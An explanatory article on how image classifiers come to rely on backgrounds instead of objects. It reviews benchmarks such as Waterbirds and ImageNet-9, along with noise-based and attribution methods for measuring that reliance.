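# Using training-data influence to tell whether an image classifier relies on the object or the background

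## What it means for a classifier to rely on the background

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "cat". Almost all image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from examples. People collect thousands or millions of pictures, label each one, and run a procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. Because people don't write the rule themselves, they can't be sure in advance that it is the one they intended. A network meant to recognise objects may rely on the background instead.

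Suppose a training set contains pictures of dogs and cats, with most of the dogs photographed by the sea and most of the cats indoors. A classifier can do well on these pictures by detecting the sea. It will then label a picture of an empty sea "dog" and fail to recognize a dog lying on a carpet. It will also label a dog by the sea correctly, but the output won't show that it relied on the sea rather than the dog.

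Real classifiers both miss objects on unusual backgrounds and report objects that are absent. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a test of a commercial labelling service on photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a classifier can label a green hillside with no animals on it as a "herd of grazing sheep".

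From here on, the object is the set of pixels that show the thing the label names, and the background is every other pixel. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) represents this split as a mask of ones and zeros. Multiplying the picture by the mask leaves the object, and multiplying it by one minus the mask leaves the background.

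### Why training rewards any cue that works

A neural network is a long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given the pixels of a picture, the formula returns a score. Take two classes, with y = +1 for a dog and y = −1 for a cat, and let a positive score f mean "dog". The loss measures how bad the score is for a picture whose label is known, and a usual choice is

loss = log(1 + exp(−y·f)).

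The loss is near zero for a confident right answer, about 0.69 for a score of zero, and about as large as the score's magnitude for a confident wrong answer. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over all training pictures small. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. It then shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss and repeats with another small batch of pictures. Minimizing the average training loss is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is what "standard training" means below.

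A classifier can lower its average loss by using anything in the picture that helps predict the label, whether that is the dog or the sea behind it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that a model can also improve its test accuracy with any correlation that carries over from the training pictures to the test pictures. The correlation between dogs and the sea carries over because researchers usually set aside part of the same collection for testing. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that had to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved.

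*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) works out how much weight each cue gets in a simplified model, a linear classifier whose cues are each right with a fixed probability and are independent given the label. With unlimited data, a cue that is right a fraction p of the time gets a vote of log(p/(1−p)), and the classifier adds up the votes. If the animal's shape, as far as the network can detect it, is right 90% of the time and the background 95%, their votes are 2.2 and 2.9. A dog by the sea scores 5.1 because both cues favour "dog". A dog indoors scores 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 because the background favours "cat", so the classifier mislabels it even though training has succeeded by its own measure.

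A classifier can rely on the background even when the object settles the label every time. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples. Each example had one feature that always matched the label, a second that was ten times larger but matched it only 90% of the time, and 298 random numbers. The classifier fitted every training example, yet its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the large feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Gradient descent on this loss gradually moves towards the rule that separates the classes with the smallest weights, and a large feature needs only a small weight. The classifier therefore relied on the large feature and used the random numbers to memorize the training examples where that feature did not match the label.

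How quickly a network learns a feature also affects how much it relies on it. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a network on pictures of birds and every few epochs (passes through the training data) fed it the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The score from the background settled much sooner than the score from the bird. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that when the true signal is a combination of two inputs and the shortcut is a single input, a small two-layer network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and the shortcut then hinders learning of the signal. Accuracy tends to 1 on examples that fit the shortcut and to 0 on examples that break it. The proof assumes that examples that break the shortcut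 become vanishingly rare. When they remain a fixed share of the data, simulations in the same paper suggest that the network eventually learns the signal without forgetting the shortcut, and most real datasets are probably closer to that case.

### Waterbirds and the group of 56

The sea behind dogs is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but does not make the label true. A training image that breaks the usual pairing, such as a cat by the sea, is a counterexample, also called a "minority-group" or "bias-conflicting" example. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of object and background.

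The standard benchmark for all this is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built from two existing collections. They took bird photographs from a dataset known as CUB, cut out each bird along its outline, and pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake or a forest. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) from landbirds. In the training set 95% of the birds of each kind stand in front of the matching background. Roder and Schweighofer list the resulting counts:

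| Group | Training images | Share | Result of the rule "water means waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |

A program that labels each picture by its background alone is right on 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures, or 95.0%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. A model that fails on all 56 waterbirds on land and on nothing else still scores 98.8% overall.

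Trained networks do show this gap. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, a ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) reached an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but 60.0% on the worst group. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem, because the network had fitted every group in the training data perfectly, including the 56 images. When they stopped training after one epoch, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background rule alone would give. That fits the finding that networks learn the background first.

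Average accuracies on Waterbirds can be compared only when they weight the groups the same way. The test set, unlike the training set, splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so that there are enough rare cases to measure. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their shares in the training set when they average, but others do not. For the same standard model, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 98.1% with training shares as weights, 88.1% with equal weights, and 70.7% on the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer report a plain test average of 93.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% for their own standard model. Because 93.6% is a plain average and Sagawa and colleagues' 97.3% is a weighted one, the difference doesn't show that Roder and Schweighofer's model is worse.

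Roder and Schweighofer also found this gap in general-purpose models that had not been trained on Waterbirds. Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text, scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on the worst group, even with a prompt to ignore the background. CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions, scored 60.0% and 31.5%. Some of these errors may come from mistakes about which birds count as waterbirds rather than reliance on the background.

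### Three meanings of "noise"

Writers on this subject use "noise" to mean at least three things, and a remedy for one may not help with another. In the title *Noise or Signal*, it means the background, such as sea, grass or carpet, which has no bearing on what the object is. A perfectly sharp picture may contain this kind of noise.

Noise can also mean random damage to the pixels, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. People usually count blur, fog and heavy compression as noise too. This damage affects both the object and the background, and it is unrelated to the label unless some classes have worse pictures than others.

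Labels can also be wrong. Researchers sometimes add wrong labels on purpose. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), for example, describes a dataset of coloured digits in which each label flips with probability 0.25. More often the errors are accidental. *Noisy Ostracods* (2024), a dataset of photographs of tiny crustaceans, separates label errors from "feature errors", meaning lost or damaged image content, because a curator can correct a wrong label but usually has to delete a damaged image.

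Some labels in Waterbirds are wrong. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) puts the error rate in CUB at about 4%, though confusing two species of gull does no harm here because both are waterbirds. A bug in the script that built Waterbirds is more serious. The script searched species names for "tern", and Alavi found that it also matched "Western", so it labelled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, both landbirds, as waterbirds. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, had already noted landbirds with the wrong label, and a corrected version of the dataset exists. In the original, any of these birds that the script placed on land count among the 56 waterbirds on land. In testing, a classifier that correctly identifies a meadowlark in a forest as a landbird is marked wrong, and the error counts in the group meant to reveal reliance on the background.

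The later sections keep the three apart: "background" for the first, "corruption" for damaged pixels, and "label error" for the third.

### What attribution can answer

Low worst-group accuracy shows that something is wrong, and one can try to find out what by tracing a single prediction back to its sources, which is called attribution. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution to the features of the input from attribution to the training examples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) combines the two. This gives three questions to ask about an image of a dog by the sea that the classifier labeled "dog".

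Pixel attribution scores each pixel of this test image by how much it influenced the label, so the dog's pixels can be compared with the water's. Training-data attribution scores each training image instead, often with the influence function, a formula that estimates, without retraining the network, the effect of giving an image more or less weight. If the top-ranked images show dogs of every breed and posture in front of waves, the network may be relying on the water, but the ranking doesn't prove it because each of those images also contains a dog. Training feature attribution is the method for finding which pixels of those training images mattered.

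The test image alone may not explain a classifier's prediction. When a classifier labels a dog on a carpet "cat", part of the reason may be that the picture contains no sea, and no map of the picture can highlight something that is not in it. Bacha and George constructed such a case, in which the cue appeared only in the training images.

### Using the background and needing it

A classifier can use the background without needing it to get the right answer, as the votes in Alavi's model show. Suppose the background's vote is still 2.9, but the network is better at recognizing animals, so that shape is right 99% of the time and its vote is 4.6. A dog by the sea then scores 7.5, and well over a third of that comes from the sea, so a pixel map that highlighted the water would be correct. Yet the same dog indoors scores 1.7, and the network still classifies it as a dog.

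The weaker network, whose shape vote was 2.2, got the dog indoors wrong. If the same dog were pasted onto a blank surface that adds no vote for either class, the network would score 2.2 and get it right. So "without it" is ambiguous, because it can mean removing the sea or replacing it with a living room, and a model can pass the first test and fail the second. Only an experiment that changes the picture can settle such questions. Xiao and colleagues swapped backgrounds between photographs and estimated that their classifiers needed the background to get about 35% of the test images right.

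Needing the background is not always a fault. People use context too. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people react faster to an object in its expected setting, but their accuracy drops much less than a network's when that setting is missing. For this reason, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues object to methods that make a network discard the background entirely. Context could help with the wildlife photographs that Beery and colleagues studied, because many of the animals are dark, blurred, far away or half hidden by a bush.

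Whether the background is good evidence depends on how clearly the object shows and whether its pairing with the background will still hold where people use the model. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so the background can add nothing. In the example with 90% and 95%, the object does not fully determine the label, and a classifier that ignores the background is right 90% of the time. A classifier that adds the evidence from the object and the background always predicts the label the background favors, so it is right 95% of the time as long as new pictures resemble the old ones. If new pictures mostly show dogs indoors and cats at the beach, so that the background is right only 5% of the time, the second classifier's accuracy drops to 5%, while the first's stays at 90%.

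## Measuring reliance by changing the object or the background

To test whether a classifier needs the sea in the background to recognize a dog, researchers can cut the dog out of the photograph, paste it onto another background and run the classifier again. They can also use the result to check estimates from attribution methods. Cutting and pasting changes more than the background, so a good test has to separate the effect of the new background from the effects of the other changes.

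### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues built the best-known set of swapped pictures from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They merged some of these classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and called the result ImageNet-9. It has 450 test pictures per class, and random guessing is right 11% of the time.

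For the background-only pictures, they covered the rectangle around the object with copies of a strip of background from the same photograph. They avoided software that fills the gap with plausible content, because it may have learned to put an insect on a flower. For the mixed pictures, they used an algorithm to trace the object's outline, then pasted the object onto one of these backgrounds. The background comes from another picture of the same class in the Mixed-Same set, and from a picture of a random class in Mixed-Rand. For example, a dog photographed by the sea might be pasted onto a lawn from another dog picture in Mixed-Same, and onto a coral reef from a fish picture in Mixed-Rand.

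The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both sets contain pasted objects, so whatever the pasting does to accuracy should largely cancel out. The results for two copies of the same network, ResNet-50, show why this matters:

| Training data | Unmodified pictures | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 17.8% |
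| The nine broad classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points | 43.6% |

The two copies are equally accurate on unmodified pictures, and both lose about 20 points on Mixed-Rand. The first copy loses 14 of those points on Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the label, and the second loses only 6. The background gap is therefore about 6 points for the first copy and 14 for the second, so the second relies more on the background even though both lose the same amount on Mixed-Rand.

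Across the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. They couldn't explain why the two ranges differed. Training on finer classes shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on sixteen times as much data hardly changed it.

Random backgrounds are a mild test of whether a classifier relies on the background. Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the classifier predict the background's class.

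The same caution about pasting applies to their estimate that classifiers need the background for about 35% of the test images. They counted every image that the classifier got right in the original and wrong in Mixed-Rand. That classifier, which they trained on a smaller set, lost 12 points of accuracy between the originals and Mixed-Same, so pasting probably accounts for some of the 35%.

More accurate networks were better at using the background and less affected when it changed. Among the five networks trained on the nine classes, the least accurate got 41.5% of the background-only pictures right and had a gap of 22.0 points, while the most accurate got 45.7% right and had a gap of 13.0 points. These results are compatible because, in terms of the votes in Alavi's model, a better network gets a somewhat larger vote from the background and a much larger one from the object, so the object's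 vote is more often the larger one when the two disagree.

Despite that trend, more pre-training may not solve the problem. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports larger gaps for networks with advanced pre-training, such as DINOv2, than for standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The smallest gap in that comparison, 2.4 points, was for a model designed to mask out the background.

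*LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports results for three recent image encoders pre-trained on captioned pictures. Their accuracy is 17.2, 18.1 and 18.7 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the unmodified pictures. Subtracting their losses on Mixed-Same leaves background gaps of 11.3, 11.1 and 12.1 points. The paper's own encoder, listed first, has the smallest drop on both sets, but its background gap is slightly larger than the second encoder's.

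### What else a pasted picture changes

A pasted object can have a rough edge, an unusual size or a new position, any of which can change a classifier's answer. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, checked for such effects by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings. Li set aside any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 such pictures changed by more than 8. Two of 20 classifiers failed this check on one set of photographs and six on another. The check compares totals, so a classifier could still pass if pasting made some of its right answers wrong and as many wrong ones right.

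Li also combined eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background to measure how much the choice of background matters. Compared with the same objects on plain grey, the average accuracy of 20 ImageNet classifiers fell by 51 points for airplanes in front of buildings but by only 4 for airplanes in front of clouds. Accuracy fell by 24 points for cats on the sea. For dogs, it stayed within about 2 points of the accuracy on grey against all eight backgrounds, including the sea, so someone who had tested these classifiers only on dogs would have concluded that backgrounds don't matter. One possible reason for the dog result is that ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and Li counted the probabilities of all of them towards "dog".

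Li then used half of the 40 classifiers to find the hardest pairing, the assignment of one background to each object on which they did worst. On new photographs, 14 classifiers from the other half, all of which had passed the pasting check, scored 43.7% on this pairing and 50.3% on random ones. Blurring the edges of the pasted objects or trimming them by a pixel hardly changed this drop. The size of a background effect therefore depends on who chose the backgrounds and how, so gaps from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

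In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) ranked ImageNet's classes by how similarly existing classifiers represent them, then pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly distant classes. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as the distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 points between the nearest and farthest backgrounds. The trend held after statistical controls for the object's size, its placement and the visibility of the pasted edge. Measuring distance with WordNet, a dictionary-like database of word meanings, gave a curve of a different shape. Accuracy rose with distance for a minority of backgrounds, more often rooms and other human settings than nature scenes.

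Bersch and colleagues also tested each part by itself. The models' accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower on objects against a plain or patterned neutral background than on the original photographs. With the object removed, six models still averaged 13.3% accuracy across 1,000 classes. The researchers had filled the hole left by the object with inpainting software, under human supervision, so the worry about invented insects applies here to some extent.

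Size and position are harder to control because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, as *Corner Cases* (2025) points out about ImageNet. A small dog in a corner may be misclassified because of its size and position alone. Li gave every object the same size and centred it. *ForAug* (2025) instead measures the effect of position by comparing accuracy across the cells of a three-by-three grid. Pictures with the object removed can also reveal its size. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects alone, it still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, and they attribute this to the visible size of the covered rectangle.

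An average over many pictures also gives little information about what a model's reaction to the background means in any one of them. *DECAF* (You, 2026) gradually reveals pairs of ImageNet-9 pictures with the same object and different backgrounds, and records the difference between the model's scores for the two pictures at each stage. If the complete pictures get clearly different scores, it classes earlier differences in the same direction as evidence and those in the opposite direction as contradiction. If the complete pictures get nearly the same score, it classes all the earlier differences as fragility.

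In cases from 72 models where the total reaction was almost equal, the largest of the three components matched the model's behaviour in a separate test 96.4% of the time. The size of the reaction matched it 35.0% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Revealing the pictures in a different way raised the total reaction by nearly 80%, but the evidence component hardly changed. A strong reaction to a half-hidden sea may therefore be unrelated to how the model labels the whole photograph.

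### Adding random noise to one region

Adding noise avoids pasted edges and leaves the dog where it was. It requires only a mask of the object. If random noise on the sea lowers accuracy, the classifier was using something in that region.

For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) hired people to outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes. They named this dataset RIVAL10. They then added Gaussian noise (random amounts drawn from a bell curve) to every pixel of either the object or the background. They used seven strengths, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

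The raw difference between the two accuracies would be a poor measure, because a network that copes well with any noise can't show a large one. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest difference possible. Write a_obj for accuracy with a noisy object, a_bg for accuracy with a noisy background and ā for their mean. The relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_obj) / (2·min(ā, 1 − ā)).

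The denominator is the widest gap possible for a given mean ā, since accuracy lies between 0 and 1. If ā is at most one half, the widest gap is 2ā, reached when a_obj is 0 and a_bg is 2ā. If ā is above one half, the widest gap is 2(1 − ā), reached when a_bg is 1 and a_obj is 2ā − 1. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

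Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 0.60 with a noisy object and 0.80 with a noisy background. The gap is 0.20, and the largest gap possible with a mean accuracy of 0.70 is 0.60, so the score is 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. A second classifier with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.98 has a gap of only 0.08, but the largest gap possible with its mean of 0.94 is 0.12, so its score is 0.67. Relative to the largest possible gap, the second classifier depends more on the object.

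On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object, but for some classes they were more sensitive to noise on the background. Moayeri and colleagues name these classes as ships and birds in a chart caption, but as ships and cats in their text. Birds fit their other evidence better. In heat maps for the pictures where the network seemed to attend least to the object, they found water and coasts behind ships, and twigs and branches around birds. Heat maps would not have replaced the noise test, though, because their average overlap with the objects was about the same for all the models, including models whose scores under noise were far apart.

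The ranking depends on the strength of the noise. Vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches, sometimes scored lower than ResNets under weak noise, but their scores rose as the noise got stronger, while those of ResNets stayed about the same. Region size also matters, because equal noise on every pixel changes a wide sea more in total than the small dog in front of it. A small object can therefore make a classifier look more dependent on the background than it is. When Moayeri and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same total noise in both regions, the main results held, though the differences between classes became slightly smaller.

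### Core accuracy and its revision

Outlining objects by hand takes a lot of work, and an outline doesn't show which part of the background matters. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) instead got their masks from a network trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, because individual units in such networks often respond to things that people can name. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five units that contributed most to the label. Workers looked at the pictures that activated each unit most strongly and voted on whether the highlighted region was part of the object. They judged 1,000 units "core" and 160 "spurious". Each unit's heat map then served as a mask for 65 pictures of the class.

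In one of the most striking results, a standard ResNet-50 recognized 95.4% of clean pictures of drakes. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

Singla and Feizi summarized such results in two numbers. Core accuracy is the accuracy with noise on the spurious regions, and spurious accuracy is the accuracy with noise on the core regions. A classifier that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. For the four standard networks they tested, noise on either kind of region lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so the networks seemed not to distinguish between the two.

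A year later, the same two researchers and a third revised that comparison in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), which described three weaknesses in it. The two accuracies came from different pictures and even different classes, because only a minority of classes had any spurious unit. The spurious masks were also less reliable than the core masks. Workers confirmed that the mask stayed on the same feature from picture to picture for 87% of the spurious units, against 96% of the core ones. Finally, the two kinds of mask could overlap, so that noise meant for the background also fell on the object.

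In the revised version, Singla and colleagues measure both accuracies on the same pictures. They expand the core mask to cover the object more fully and count everything outside it as spurious. They combine the two accuracies with the RIVAL10 formula. Over 42 models, the resulting score averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks such as ResNet and 0.23 for transformers. Two networks differed by 0.37 points in ordinary accuracy but by 9.23 points in core accuracy.

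Stronger noise might well narrow or reverse the difference found for transformers. The noise used here had a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is near the bottom of the range in the RIVAL10 experiments. Transformers also did relatively badly in those experiments when the noise was weak.

### Photographs of the cue without the object

A classifier can do well on images with swapped backgrounds and still label an empty beach "dog". Even the stronger network in the voting example would do this, because there is no animal in the picture to outweigh the background's vote.

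Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, tested for this error with ordinary photographs, without pasting, masks or noise. Their best example is the hummingbird. A feeder is fully visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%. Four classifiers chose the label "hummingbird" for photographs of feeders with no bird, even for some feeders with bees on them, although "bee" was also an available label. Similarly, graffiti led to the label "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves led to "koala".

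The full dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the nine million pictures in a public collection by how strongly each one activated the cue in one network. They kept a picture if two people agreed that it showed the cue and not the object, and if at least two of four classifiers gave it the wrong label. The method needs no object outlines, but it needs a large supply of new pictures and people to check them.

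The score is the chance that the classifier gives the label a higher probability on a random genuine test picture of the class than on a random cue-only picture, which doesn't contain the object. A perfect classifier scores 1. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network trained on the usual 1,000 classes, averaged 0.803, so in about one comparison in five it gave the label a higher probability on the picture without the object.

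Pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, raised the score of the same architecture to 0.910. Neuhaus and colleagues had expected some improvement because feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own labels in that collection. Models pre-trained on still larger collections did no better, and the best of them scored about 0.92.

These scores don't give the error rate for feeders in general, because the pictures entered the dataset only if they had already fooled two classifiers. The selection may also be unfair to particular models. The lowest score that Neuhaus and colleagues report, 0.630, belongs to the network whose features ranked the candidate pictures, and a smaller version of ConvNeXt was one of the four classifiers that helped choose them. A high score also doesn't rule out reliance on cues missing from the list. For example, Singla and Feizi's method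 had missed the bird feeder when applied to the same class.

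## Finding which pixels of the test image drove the label

Pixel attribution needs only the trained network and a single photograph, whereas swapping the background or adding noise to it requires someone to outline the dog and decide what to change. People usually display the attribution scores as a heat map over the photograph. If most of the heat is on the water, the network may be relying on the water. But the heat can fall there for other reasons, including how the method computes its scores.

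### Scores from gradients

The simplest attribution score is the input gradient. Unlike the gradient used in training, it is taken with respect to the pixels, with the parameters held fixed. If S(x) is the network's score for "dog" on picture x, the attribution of pixel i is ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which S changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes two problems with this gradient score. One is that the maps look like scattered specks, possibly because a pixel's gradient can change sharply between two copies of a photograph that look identical to a person. The other is saturation. Once a feature has raised the label's score as far as it can, a small change to the feature barely affects that score, so the feature's gradient is near zero however important it was.

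SmoothGrad addresses the specks. It adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient map, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the n maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x + noiseₖ.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range, and they saw little further change beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. Bacha and George used nearly the same settings in 2025.

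Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, addresses saturation. It compares the picture x with a baseline x′, usually a black image, and averages the gradient over all the blends between the two. With F as the network's output, the attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient map assigns zero attribution to the only input. Integrated gradients instead multiplies the average slope between a baseline input, here 0, and the actual input by the distance between them. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second, so the attribution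 is 0.5 times 2, or 1, which equals the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the network's outputs at the input x and the baseline x′, a property called completeness.

Many ways of dividing credit between the dog and the sea satisfy completeness, so a map that gives 60% to the dog and 40% to the sea shows only one of them. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that any path from the baseline to the picture gives complete attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3. If the first input is the evidence from the dog and the second is the evidence from the sea, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the dog, because its evidence is smaller along the whole path. The Shapley method, which adds the inputs in every possible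 order and averages the results, gives half to each. For a network that needs both, the sea's share is therefore either zero or half, depending on the method.

The map also depends on the baseline. A pixel with the same value as the baseline always gets zero attribution, because the first factor in the formula is zero. If the baseline is black, a black dog in front of a bright sea gets none, and all the attribution goes to the sea, whichever of the two the network used.

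### Scores for whole regions

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed for convolutional networks, works on regions instead of pixels. Such a network turns the picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where some pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer of the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, each grid has 14 × 14 cells. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the "dog" score with respect to every cell, averages it over each grid Aᵏ to get a weight αₖ, adds the grids together using those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

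Grad-CAM = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

If one grid responds to fur and another to waves, and both have positive weights for "dog", the heat map covers the dog and the sea. The map is blurry, but it depends on the chosen label, so in a photograph of a dog and a cat, the "cat" map marks the cat.

Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad partly by whether its maps highlighted the object and not the background, and Selvaraju and colleagues judged Grad-CAM partly by how accurately a box drawn around the highlighted region located the object. These standards are poorly suited to finding background reliance, because a correct map of a network that relies on the background would do badly on both. Sundararajan and colleagues recognized this problem. One of their maps gives credit to the leaf under a cabbage butterfly, and you can't tell from a score based on a box around the butterfly whether the method or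 the network is at fault.

Occlusion is more direct. It involves covering a patch of the picture, running the network again and recording how far the score falls. But the network may react to the cover itself. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which blacking out parts of a picture made a ResNet-50 label a corgi "doormat" and a panda "soccer ball".

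Vision transformers allow a cleaner version because they take a picture as a list of patches, called tokens, and can run on a shorter list. Kang and colleagues used a model that cuts each picture into 196 tokens. They removed one token at a time and defined its influence as

Δₖ = p(all tokens) − p(all tokens except k),

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label.

Removing one token at a time can miss the influence of a large, uniform background. Suppose the sea fills 100 tokens and the model needs only a few of them to detect it. Removing any one token changes almost nothing, so each gets an influence near zero, even if the sea as a whole determines the label. A dog's face that fills two or three tokens has few or no spare tokens, so removing one can have a larger effect. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their score captures each token's separate effect and leaves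 out interactions.

### From a map to a measure of reliance

To turn a map into a number, one can add up the attribution outside the object and divide by the total. Adhikari and Mopuri (2024), in *Lost in Context*, write this as

background share = Σ A·(1 − M) / Σ A,

where A is the attribution map, M is the object mask and the sums run over all pixels. Some methods also give negative scores. These need separate treatment, since positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel in the total.

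The background's share of the attribution means little without its share of the image area. Suppose the dog fills 20% of the image and the background gets 40% of the attribution. If the attribution were spread evenly, the background would get 80%. Instead, the average background pixel gets only a sixth as much as the average dog pixel. If the dog fills 60% of the image, the same 40% share means that the average background pixel gets as much as the average dog pixel.

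Adhikari and Mopuri found that the background's share was about the same for objects filling less than 20% of the picture as for objects filling 30–50%, and concluded that object size has little effect on how much a model uses the background. But smaller objects leave more background, so if the share stays the same, each background pixel contributes less on average.

Kang and colleagues used two ratios. The average ratio divides the mean influence of the tokens outside a box around the object by the mean influence of those inside, which corrects for area. The maximum ratio divides the influence of the most influential token outside the box by that of the most influential token inside. They treated a value above 1 as a sign of a spurious cue.

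They applied both to ImageNet's validation pictures, leaving out 11,221 whose boxes covered more than 160 of the 196 tokens. The three models had the same architecture but different training. One learned from labels in the usual way. The other two began with training that needs no labels: DINO learns to match the outputs of a second copy of the network, and MAE learns to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. The mean ratios were:

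| Training method | Maximum ratio, all three models correct | Average ratio, all three models correct | Maximum ratio, at least one model wrong | Average ratio, at least one model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

On the 26,317 pictures that all three models got right, DINO's ratios were little more than half those of the other two models, so the training method seems to matter even when the architecture is the same. DINO's advantage was much smaller on the other 12,458 pictures. It may not extend to related models, since DINO's successor, DINOv2, had larger background gaps than standard networks in the swapped-background comparison described earlier.

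Kang and colleagues also found higher maximum ratios for small objects. For the model trained with labels, on pictures that all three models got right, the mean maximum ratio was 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 tokens and 0.51 when it covered more than 120. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because the largest of 160 values tends to exceed the largest of 30 even if the tokens are equally important. The average ratio rose from 0.37 for the small boxes to 0.64 for the large ones.

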